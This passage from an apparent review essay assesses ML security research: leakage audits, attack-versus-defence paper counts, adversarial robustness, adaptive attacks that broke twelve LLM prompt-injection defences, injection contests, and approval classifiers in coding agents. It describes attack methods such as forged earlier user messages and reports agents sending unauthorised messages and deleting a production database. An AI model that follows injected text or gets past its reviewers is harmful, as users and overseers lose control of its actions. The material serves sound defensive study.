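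The reviewers counted 47 papers with data leakage, but they labeled 27 of those cases only "likely". They used this label when, for example, the test data had been online before the model's training ended. Evertz and colleagues tested for such leakage by asking seven models to complete 100 commit messages (programmers' notes on a change) and 100 functions from a public collection of vulnerable code. The models reproduced none of them, even approximately.

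That is a reason to doubt some of the 27 cases but not to dismiss them, because a model may benefit from having seen an example even if it cannot recite it. However, the 20% experiment repeated the leaked examples over ten rounds of training on a narrow task. A few files among the vast amount of text used to train a commercial model probably have a smaller effect.

Leakage could make the attack in a jailbreak paper look too weak, whereas it makes a method for finding vulnerable code look too good. If a developer has trained a model to refuse the jailbreaks in a public collection, a test with that collection will make the model look safer than it is.

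### Whether a flawed paper misled anyone

The reviewers examined only papers and the code and data that came with them, so these audits cannot show whether flawed results harmed any organisation. For that to happen, someone there must have read the result or bought a product based on it, relied on the inflated figure, and made a worse choice than they otherwise would have.

The interviews by Mink and colleagues suggest that direct harm to practitioners is uncommon, since many people who build models had never heard of the field and found its papers hard to use. Other researchers are more likely to be harmed. A team that compares its detector with a published one has to beat the published score, and if that score is inflated, a sound method may look like a failure and never be published. Vendors also read papers, so a customer who has never heard of DREBIN could still buy a detector tested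 in the same way.

The audits also don't measure how wrong each paper is. Evertz and colleagues used their own experiments to measure the effects of pitfalls and did not rerun the 72 papers' experiments. They describe the measured effects as illustrations. They report only aggregate findings to avoid embarrassing anyone, so a practitioner who relies on one of the papers can't look up its problems. Arp and colleagues reran published methods, but only in four areas, which they chose because they had worked in them.

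The audits also lack a comparison group. A company that tests a detector on last year's traffic may leak data between training and testing just as badly as an academic, and a vendor may leave the false-positive rate out of its brochure. The audits show that published evaluations often fall short of good practice, but they can't show that practitioners would do better to trust some other source.

### More attacks than defences

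Even sound papers could fail practitioners by answering the wrong question, for instance if many show how to break systems and few show how to protect them. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) tried to measure this imbalance. He took 16 "systematisation" papers, which are reviews that organise the research on one topic, and labelled the works they cite as attacks or defences. After removing duplicates, he counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers per defence paper.

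The ratio of attack papers to defence papers varied widely by venue. It was 2.10 for security conferences and journals. Three leading machine-learning conferences had more defence papers than attack papers, with ratios of 0.82 at NeurIPS, 0.84 at ICML and 0.95 at ICLR. Computer-vision conferences had more attack papers, with ratios of 4.64 at CVPR and 17 at ECCV.

These figures describe what 16 sets of reviewers chose to cite, so they depend on which reviews are included. One review, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attacks and five defences. Another, on certified robustness, cites 162 defences and 19 attacks. Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer. Leaving out either review changes the result considerably. The totals below add up Zhang's counts for each review. They are higher than his totals because they count a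 paper once for every review that cites it.

| Reviews included | Attacks | Defences | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| Without the review of black-box attacks | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
| Without the review of certified robustness | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| Without both | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |

Attacks outnumber defences in every row, but the size of the gap depends on a single review. The low ratios at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are especially sensitive to the choice of reviews. The review of certified robustness could account for up to 162 of the 518 defence papers, and machine-learning conferences probably publish much of this mathematical work. A different selection of reviews might have raised these ratios above 1.

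The labels also involve judgement. Zhang counted anti-facial-recognition tools as attacks because they defeat a model, although someone using one to keep a photograph out of a face database would call it a defence. He does not report how often two people would give a paper the same label.

The imbalance at security conferences is better supported, because Apruzzese and colleagues had already found it by another method. They counted every relevant paper that four of these conferences published in three years, whether or not it was cited, and about 72% were attack papers, or roughly 2.6 for each defence paper. The two counts cover different years and use different rules, but in both there are at least twice as many attack papers as defence papers.

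Zhang also looked at 21 other surveys. He could calculate a ratio for 15 of them, and the average was 2.15, with a range from 0.3 to 5.1. These surveys broaden the evidence but have the same weakness as the 16 reviews, because a survey of membership inference attacks will naturally cite more attacks than a survey of defences against them.

### What the counts say about incentives

Zhang thinks researchers write more attack papers because academia rewards them more. An attack paper only has to demonstrate one way to make a system fail. A defence paper makes a claim about all attackers within some limit, including those who know about the defence, so a single counterexample refutes it. Reviewers therefore ask more of defences, and researchers can be embarrassed when somebody breaks a defence they published.

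He adds several other pressures. Each new model gives attackers a new target and an easy claim to novelty. A surprising failure makes a better story than gradual hardening. Discovering a weakness remains prestigious even after the attack is out of date, while a defence tends to look like a temporary repair. Attacks can also be cheaper to study. Horváth and colleagues reviewed attacks that recover a neural network by measuring the physical behaviour of the chip running it. A university laboratory can do this with fairly accessible equipment, but stopping it may require redesigning the hardware.

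All this is plausible, and researchers will recognise much of it. The citation counts, however, can't tell whether it is true. The ratio of published attacks to published defences is a product of two other ratios:

published ratio = (attacks submitted / defences submitted) × (acceptance rate of attacks / acceptance rate of defences)

In a hypothetical example, one conference receives 200 attack papers and 100 defence papers and accepts 20% of each, so it publishes 40 attacks and 20 defences. Another receives 100 of each and accepts 20% of the attacks but only 10% of the defences, so it publishes 20 attacks and 10 defences. Both publish two attacks for every defence, but only the second accepts defences at a lower rate. Conference organisers have the records that could distinguish these cases, but Zhang had only the published papers.

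Even a difference in submissions wouldn't prove that rewards are to blame, because there is no natural ratio of attack papers to defence papers to compare it with. One defence can stop many attacks, and researchers may need to find ten ways to break a system before anyone can design a good way to protect it. Zhang does not ask for equal numbers. He answers the argument that attacks must come first by noting that the gap widened between 2017 and 2022, when it should have narrowed as the field matured. The gap was largest in 2021, before the rush to study chatbots gave researchers a new kind of system to explore. That is his best evidence, though a few reviews with particular interests could also have widened the gap in those years.

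Another of his explanations weighs against the others. Companies often keep their defences private, which may partly explain why the literature contains few of them. To that extent, the defences exist but are unpublished, and better rewards for academic defence papers wouldn't change that.

The most serious objection, which Zhang discusses at length, is that practitioners need somebody to turn the existing defence papers into software that runs fast enough and doesn't break anything else, rather than more papers. The engineers whom Mink and colleagues interviewed were looking for a package to install. Zhang partly accepts the objection and ends by asking for support for "defensive capacity" in general, including engineering and maintenance, but he doesn't settle which incentives would produce it. If the objection is right, publishing more defence papers could improve the ratio without helping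 practitioners, particularly if many of the new defences later fail.

### What a paper is for

Much of the criticism so far assumes that research should be useful to people who protect systems. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher then at Google who is known for breaking published defences, disputed part of that assumption in a 2021 talk, *Adversarial attacks that matter*. He wrote in the slides, "I don't care if a defense is robust", and said that he cared about learning something new. On this view, a paper can be good even if its defence fails, as long as the failure teaches researchers how models work.

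History supports the argument. In his slides, Carlini traces one early line of work on adversarial examples to an interest in generalisation (how models handle inputs they haven't seen), and only a parallel line to security. Goodfellow had already defended research on small changes to images in similar terms.

But in the same talk, Carlini urged researchers to attack and defend real systems with realistic threat models. He gave the scientific reason that real systems raise problems benchmarks leave out. Someone attacking a malware detector can make almost no queries and doesn't know which features the software extracts from a file, and the usual limits on pixel changes don't apply. Methods built for benchmarks may fail under these conditions, and researchers would learn something from finding out why. Practical and curiosity-driven research therefore overlap more here than the quotation suggests.

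Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that many attacks are too unlikely, or too easy to stop by other means, to justify making the model robust. They want benchmarks with threat models closer to real use, as a separate direction from work on "lab" threat models, which they still consider valuable for understanding what models can and can't do.

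Carlini's argument justifies some of the practices the audits found, but not others. A paper that tries to explain why neural networks make strange mistakes doesn't need to give a cost in money or test a real product. It can be criticised for omitting these if its introduction says the work will protect self-driving cars. The argument doesn't justify the field's choice of subjects, because 63% of papers could be about images even if every paper were instructive. Only funders, conference organisers and researchers choosing different topics can change that.

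A paper's purpose doesn't excuse leakage, sampling bias or the surrogate fallacy. If DREBIN's score depends partly on which store an app came from, readers learn something false about detecting malware, which matters as much to a researcher who cares only about knowledge as to a security team.

Apruzzese and colleagues found that about half of the 88 papers they audited had released code. Machine-learning research moves fast and peer reviewers miss errors, so later researchers need the code to find them. The auditors want more researchers to release code under what they call a "just culture", in which colleagues learn from mistakes instead of assigning blame. Without such a culture, an author who suspects a mistake has a reason to keep the code private.

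Released code may not run, and the audit's figure doesn't measure how often it does. Code that uses a language model can also run without errors but give different results if the provider has changed the model without changing its name. Evertz and colleagues ask authors to record the exact model version, date of access, prompts and settings. Even with full documentation, some results on closed models will become impossible to repeat once providers withdraw those models.

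## What happens when published defences are tested again

An audit can show that researchers tested a defence badly, but someone has to attack the defence again to find out how much weaker it is than its paper reported. Researchers first re-tested defences for image classifiers, for which robust accuracy has an exact definition.

### Robust accuracy and its cost

Take n test images x₁ to xₙ with true labels y₁ to yₙ, and an attacker who may change each colour value by at most ε. The robust accuracy of a classifier f with parameters θ is

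R(θ) = (1/n) · #{ i : f_θ(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε }

where # counts images and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any one value. Nobody can try every δ, so testers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. If the attack misses a change that would have worked, the measured figure is too high. A robust accuracy measured in this way is therefore an upper bound, which later attacks can lower but not raise.

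Adversarial training makes the attacker part of the training problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker chooses the change δ that raises the loss L most (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses parameters θ that keep this worst loss low (the outer minimum). In practice, for each batch of images, a gradient attack searches for a harmful δ, and the trainer then adjusts θ to do better on the altered images. With ten attack steps per image, this takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

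RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with ε set to 8 on a colour scale of 0 to 255. In April 2026 it listed 98 defended models and one ordinary model for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
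| Best model on the list | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first column matters to a product owner because it reflects mistakes on customers who have done nothing wrong. On a million harmless images, the ordinary model makes 52,200 mistakes, the 2018 model 128,600 and the best model 63,200. If a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the 2018 model was worth using only when attackers sent at least 15% of the images. For the best model, the threshold is about 1.5%. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm, that threshold falls to about one attack in 6,700 images.

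This comparison favours the best model, which is a much larger network trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. An ordinary model with the same resources would probably score above 94.78%. An attacker who knows the best model's parameters can still fool it on about a quarter of images. With five suitable images, the attacker would have a 78% chance of fooling it at least once. Robustness also reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the top model on RobustBench classifies 75.22% of unaltered images correctly and 42.66% under attack.

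### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a defence

Designers usually test a defence against attacks that already exist. Such a test can only overestimate how secure the defence is, and the overestimate can be large because the designers know the attacks in advance and can tune the defence until it passes. A real attacker can study the finished defence and try a different attack.

In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-tested nine defences from a single machine-learning conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven of the nine made gradients useless to an attacker, for instance by adding a step that rounded or randomised the input. Gradient attacks then failed even though adversarial examples still existed. The researchers worked around this, in some cases by replacing the added step with a smooth approximation, and broke six of the seven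 completely and the other partly.

Designers responded by running adaptive attacks themselves. Florian Tramèr and three colleagues examined 13 later defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Most of the designers had tried such attacks, but Tramèr's team broke all 13 defences by fitting attacks more carefully to each one.

A standard battery of strong attacks, such as the AutoAttack battery used by RobustBench, catches many of the same errors with less effort. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that a large study with AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than almost all the original evaluations had. Two defences published at leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 each have less than 0.3% robust accuracy on the leaderboard.

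But AutoAttack is also a fixed set of attacks. One defence from 2021 scored 71.28% against it and 64.20% after testers added adversarial examples made on a related model. The leaderboard's introduction, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, calls adaptive evaluations "very time-consuming" and impossible to standardise. Each defence needs its own attack, and the result depends on the attacker's skill and patience.

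### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argued in *The Attacker Moves Second* that language model researchers had forgotten this lesson. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences of four kinds.

| Approach | Defences | How they work |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Extra text reminds the model whose instructions count or what to refuse |
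| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | The model learns from examples of attacks |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | A separate classifier flags suspicious text |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel, MELON | A hidden check reveals whether outside text has taken control |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten defences target prompt injection. For most of the 12, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero.

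Each automated attack repeatedly proposes texts, scores the target's responses and uses the most promising texts to write better ones. In one version, an attacking model read the method section of the paper on the defence, then made five attempts in each of 32 sessions per target, learning from its scores. In another, Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested variations, with up to 800 queries per target. For the filters, the attacker also saw the classifier's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues assumed large computing resources because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much computing it would take.

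The learning attack succeeded against RPO 98% of the time and against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel every time, although Data Sentinel's designers had reported almost no misses. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools such as email and a calendar, succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time. The search attack succeeded 96% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues tested the other seven defences on AgentDojo too. Here are their results with two of the underlying models. The last column gives the share of the benchmark's user tasks that the Gemini agent completed.

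| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
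| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

The GPT-5 Mini columns are the clearest evidence against fixed tests. The model resisted the fixed attack every time with no added defence, so a designer could have added almost any defence and reported an attack success rate of zero. The search attack still succeeded three times in four.

The paper's claim that prompting defences add no robustness fits the results for Gemini better than those for GPT-5 Mini. With GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, though part of that drop may be chance, because the attack ran once per test case and its results vary a lot between runs. PIGuard helped with both models, but with it the Gemini agent completed 39% of its tasks, down from 74%.

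The min-max formula helps explain why the training defences failed. Adversarial training for images searches for a new worst case at every step. Nasr and colleagues compare the language-model defences to earlier image defences that trained against fixed or weak attacks and also failed once attackers adapted.

MELON shows how much an attacker can gain from knowing how a defence works. It runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same actions again, outside text must have caused them. With Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time without details of this design and 95% of the time with them.

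People did even better than the search attack. More than 500 took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, where they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded on every one, while the search succeeded on 69%. The best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded on 75%. The comparison favours people because it sets hundreds of them against one run of a program, but an organisation with a public product may well face that many attackers.

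Most individual attempts failed, however. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against the undefended agent and 0.4% against MELON. MELON did not help GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, where the rate was 1.9% without it and 2.4% with it. Each comparison used only one user task and one attack goal, and participants decided how hard to try, so little can be concluded from small differences.

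The 12 defences also leave out an important design, systems that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text. Nasr and colleagues excluded these because the attacks they were testing were bound to fail in most of the chosen tasks. Their results are strong evidence against patching a model with prompts, training examples or filters, but they don't show that every defence fails.

### Contests with hundreds of attackers

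Microsoft's LLMail-Inject was the largest public contest on indirect prompt injection with added defences. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMail-Inject* that 839 participants made 461,640 submissions in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant to try to make it send a message without the user's permission. The organisers chose email because researchers had already shown that such attacks work on real products, citing EchoLeak as an example.

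Participants knew how the defences worked but couldn't see the assistant's replies, only which stages of the attack had succeeded. For an attack to succeed fully, the email had to reach the model, get past the defence and trigger the right action with the right details. After the first phase, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks.

The submissions contained 208,095 distinct texts. About 29,000 made the assistant send the message, but the defences caught all but about 3,000 of these, or roughly nine in ten, even though the attackers knew about the defences. A language model acting as a judge did best, catching 99.4% of attacks. Attackers needed five to six times as many attempts to beat it as to beat the text classifiers, which caught 60% to 68%. Combining all the defences reduced the attackers' success further.

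The organisers later replayed attacks on other models. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o, 47% against GPT-5 mini and 32% against Meta SecAlign, where the success rate had stayed below 5% on older benchmarks. But in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) tested Meta SecAlign with 4,300 attacks from the same contest, and it sent no unauthorised messages when told to summarise the emails and flag anything suspicious. The set-ups differed in several ways, so the gap between 32% and 0% can't be traced to one cause, and neither figure describes the model in general.

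A contest in 2026 compared the models themselves, with 464 participants making 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply did not reveal this to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times. Every model failed at least sometimes, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes kept accumulating at a steady pace, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

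Across the whole contest, 3.2% of attempts succeeded. But participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions succeeded.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, because participants saw the preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for, while a stranger sending an email usually has neither advantage. The bound applies to conditions like those in the contest, though, and more skilled attackers or longer exchanges could lead to more successful attacks. AI companies have since replaced many of the 13 models, so the ranking is a poor guide to current products.

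### Defences that block the work

A defence can score well on security by making an agent useless. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) suspected in *AgentDyn* that existing benchmarks hid this problem. In AgentDojo, only six of 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. An agent asked to pay a bill stored in a file, for instance, can plan in advance to read the file and then send the money.

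CaMeL, one of the designs that Nasr and colleagues excluded, takes advantage of this. It turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside text, so an injected instruction can't add a step. On AgentDojo, CaMeL reduced attack success almost to zero while still completing many tasks.

Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that nobody can fully plan in advance, covering shopping, work on software projects and daily life. The average task takes 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Each task includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first, so an agent that ignores all outside instructions will fail. Li and colleagues combined the tasks with 28 attack goals to produce 560 security tests.

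Almost all of the ten defences tested failed on either security or usefulness. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and a newer version of PromptGuard let too many attacks through. CaMeL and two other defences that depend on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness. Protect AI and PIGuard could not distinguish helpful instructions from hostile ones, and agents using them completed almost nothing.

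AgentDyn's tasks are deliberately difficult for defences that plan ahead, so its results don't show that CaMeL is useless. CaMeL handles predictable work well, which may be all a company needs if its agent only pays approved invoices. AgentDyn also uses a fixed attack from AgentDojo by default. An adaptive attacker might defeat a defence that scores well on security, so the results on lost usefulness are more convincing than any good security score.

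Li and colleagues also found that 79% of the recent papers they surveyed from leading AI and security conferences focused on defences, but Zhang counted the literature more widely and found more attacks than defences. If both are right, researchers are writing plenty of defence papers on this particular problem, so a shortage of papers can't explain the lack of usable defences.

### Requests that an agent cannot check

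Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argued in May 2026 that part of the problem may have no complete solution. Many defences try to separate instructions from data, but an attacker may not need an instruction. For example, an email can claim that the head of department has approved a refund. The agent should pay if the claim is true, but the same email is an attack if the claim is false.

Their formal argument compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has faked the evidence. The agent must act with the same probability p in both, so

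chance that the attack succeeds = p
chance that the agent blocks the legitimate request = 1 − p

Because the agent has no information that distinguishes attacks from real requests, the share of attacks that succeed and the share of real requests it blocks add up to 1. A stricter agent blocks more of both, and better reasoning can't change this.

The argument depends on the agent being unable to verify the claim. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem does not prove that such pairs will always exist. An agent could check a digital signature, look up the approval in a company database or ask the user. Each check removes some of the ambiguous cases but adds delay or inconvenience. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian predict, but do not prove, that the remaining cases will become more common as agents work with less supervision.

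Their experiments show that current agents are far from this theoretical limit. In 150 scenarios, an attacking model wrote emails to an assistant whose user had not authorised it to send anything. The attacker knew the assistant's system instructions and had up to 45 attempts per scenario. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user. A mail system that keeps a reliable record of what the user wrote could expose many such forgeries, so these failures are not due to unavoidable ambiguity.

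A simple rule also helped in another test, which involved no attacker. Agents received one authorised request and one unauthorised request in the same email thread. GPT-5.4 carried out the unauthorised one in 34% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 65%. When the user stated that messages to outsiders needed approval, the rates fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and 12% for GPT-5.2. The word "always" in the title applies to agents that must act on claims they can't check, and a company can often choose not to let an agent act on such claims.

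### Whether a partial defence is worth having

A practitioner might reply that a defence which fails against a determined expert can still stop most real attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues made a similar case for defences against attackers with limited knowledge. Even Nasr and colleagues say that filters are useful against some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

Part of the dispute is about what to count. MELON's 0.4% in the human contest was the share of submissions that succeeded, whereas the search attack's 89% was the share of targets it eventually broke. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With the contest's rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, this gives:

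| Attempts on one target | No defence (11.1% each) | MELON (0.4% each) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 69% | 4% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 33% |
| 800 | Over 99% | 96% |

Attackers learn from failures, so real attempts are not independent, and the later rows probably understate the danger from a skilled attacker. The table still shows how the same defence can look excellent to a company that receives a few crude attempts and worthless to a researcher who can make 800 queries.

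*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the practitioner's side. In tests of 20 fixed attacks on agents that run commands on a computer, adding warnings about injected instructions cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. Two commercial-style safety classifiers reduced it only to about 44%. With the warnings, one model completed far more ordinary tasks, while another's completion rate fell by 16.9 percentage points.

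A fixed set of attacks is a poor substitute for an expert attacker, but a reasonable one for people who copy templates. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were copies. However, Nguyen and colleagues designed their attacks rather than sampling them from real traffic, so a company can't assume that warnings would stop three quarters of the attacks it receives.

The practitioner's argument is weakest when other people can reuse one expert's attack. If somebody publishes a template that defeats a popular filter, people with no skill can use it the same day. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. Emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's attacker wrote for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also worked on three other models, 63% to 93% of the time. But when Nguyen and colleagues repeated successful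 attacks with the same model in different agent software, only 22% still worked. An attack spreads more slowly among varied products than among thousands of companies that install the same filter unchanged.

A partial defence can increase losses if its owner trusts it too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent faces 100 attacks a year, 20% succeed, and each successful attack costs $50, the most the agent may spend without approval. The annual loss is $1,000. A filter then cuts the success rate to 2%, as advertised, and the reassured company raises the spending limit to $1,000. Two attacks now succeed each year at $1,000 each, so the annual loss rises to $2,000.

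Researchers and practitioners can therefore both be right, because they are making different decisions. Someone deciding whether an agent may send payments without approval needs to know what the best attacker could do, and one reliable attack is enough reason to limit the agent's permissions. Someone deciding whether to switch on a filter needs to know how many of the usual attacks it stops, what it costs and how often it blocks legitimate work. A filter that stops 90% of crude attacks may be well worth its price, but that rate doesn't justify letting the agent send payments without approval.

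A paper could serve both readers by stating which attacks a defence covers. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) proposes nine properties for describing an injection, such as whether its source is trusted and whether it changes the agent's memory. In one of the paper's examples, a defence that stops untrusted text from triggering sensitive actions can work as designed and still miss an instruction that the agent stores in its memory and later treats as trusted. This gap wouldn't matter for an agent without long-term memory, but a team whose agent has one would also need to control what it stores.

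## What production systems use for protection

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) catalogued the security mechanisms of 21 widely used agent systems as of April 2026, including the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. They also catalogued mechanisms from 26 security plugins and 59 academic papers, and sorted them all into five categories.

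| Mechanism | Production systems (of 21) | Plugins (of 26) | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| Runtime approval | 15 | 4 | 5 |
| Written policies | 14 | 8 | 13 |
| Trust labelling | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Intent anchoring | 0 | 0 | 5 |

They conclude that companies rely on people to keep agents safe, while researchers mostly look for ways to do without them.

### What each mechanism does

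Scope limits fix in advance what an agent can touch. For example, by default Codex can edit files only inside a chosen folder and has no network access. The strength of a limit depends on what enforces it. A bug or a successful prompt injection can defeat a check inside the application, but escaping an operating-system sandbox requires a flaw in the operating system. Limits also tend to loosen, because each click on "always allow" gives the agent more access and few products offer a way to take it back. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during a development task. Wang and colleagues blame a sandbox that let the agent write to live systems.

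Runtime approval pauses the agent to ask a person for permission, usually for one command at a time. A request to restructure a login module can trigger dozens of these prompts, and people stop reading them.

Written policies are rules about what the agent may do. Some are blocklists that software applies to every command. Others are plain-English files, such as Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, which the model is supposed to follow. An injected instruction can contradict such a file, and then only the model's judgement protects the user. A software rule, such as one that allows reading in one folder, works the same way whatever the model has read.

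Trust labelling marks data or tools as trusted or untrusted, and the labels stay with the data as it is processed. If an agent summarises a stranger's email, the summary inherits the "untrusted" label, and software can prevent it from determining who receives a payment. However, labels can spread too widely. If an agent reads 50 web pages to write a report and one of them is untrusted, the whole report may become untrusted, even if that page contributed nothing to it.

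Intent anchoring compares each action with what the user asked for. If the user wanted a summary, an attempt to send an email looks out of place. TaskShield uses a language model to make this comparison. MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a dummy task, is also a form of intent anchoring.

### How large the mismatch is

In Wang and colleagues' table, written policies have the most papers (13), and 14 of the 21 systems use them. Intent anchoring has only five papers, the same number as runtime approval. These counts contradict the abstract, which calls intent anchoring and trust labelling the categories that academics study most.

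The detailed tables name 30 different papers, about half of the 59, and some appear in more than one category. Nineteen of the 30 cover at least one mechanism that companies use, 13 cover at least one that they don't, and two do both. Wang and colleagues also cite a separate count that supports them better. Of 41 defences, 15 rely on a language model to judge the user's intent and nine or ten rely on people, which is a modest tilt towards automation.

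The differences within the policy category show more about what practitioners need. Researchers mostly propose rules that software enforces, and they expect a developer, an administrator or a model to write them. None of the 13 papers assigns this job to ordinary users. In production, five of 14 policy layers rely only on the model to obey written text, which no paper proposes. The academic designs are stronger, but few users could write the rules. Automatic rule-writing only partly solves this so far, as one system, AgentSpec, produced about 71% of the rules its test called for. A tool that turned plain English into enforceable rules more reliably would help practitioners more than another rule language.

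The two zeros in the table are also less striking than they look, because Wang and colleagues counted only mechanisms in which a person takes part, if only by writing the request. For example, they left out Salesforce's Einstein Trust Layer, which labels data inside the platform, because users can't see the labels. They also worked from public documents and acknowledge that companies may have defences they don't disclose. Such an inventory probably misses background checks most often because a hidden classifier, unlike an approval prompt, may be known only to the company.

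The figures for the popular mechanisms may instead be too high. Some of the 21 systems are toolkits such as LangChain, which offers an approval step that developers can add to their agents. The inventory counts this step whether or not developers add it.

### Classifiers that approve actions

At least one product already had something very close to intent anchoring. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*, by 25 March 2026 Anthropic was offering some customers a preview in which a classifier approved or blocked actions instead of the user. Wang and colleagues concede that intent anchoring can resemble runtime approval with a language model as the approver, so their count of zero partly depends on how they distinguished the two.

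Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the system screens an agent's actions. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. Before a riskier action, such as a shell command or a web request, a language model examines the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve the action, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain hostile instructions. A quick yes-or-no check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower check with written reasoning then reconsiders the blocked actions. A separate detector scans incoming text and warns the agent about suspected prompt injections.

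| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The second comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

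OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in late April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

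OpenAI's reviewer sees more than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer can read the output of the agent's tools and occasionally look up missing facts. It can therefore find out where a file name or job number came from, which Anthropic's classifier often can't. But it also reads text that an attacker may have written, and Trębacz and colleagues report that testers sometimes misled it into approving commands.

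Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, offers a third approach. *Gemini CLI settings (/settings command)* lists an option called "enableConseca", in which a language model writes and enforces a policy for tools based on the user's request. Conseca is also the name of a 2025 research design that Wang and colleagues list as having no production deployment. They probably missed the option, since a copy of the settings on Mintlify from 6 April 2026 already included it. However, the option is off by default and may have few users.

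Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would use the classifier from 14 August. Any claim that companies don't let a model judge an action's safety, already doubtful in April, is therefore out of date.

### Whether people are better judges

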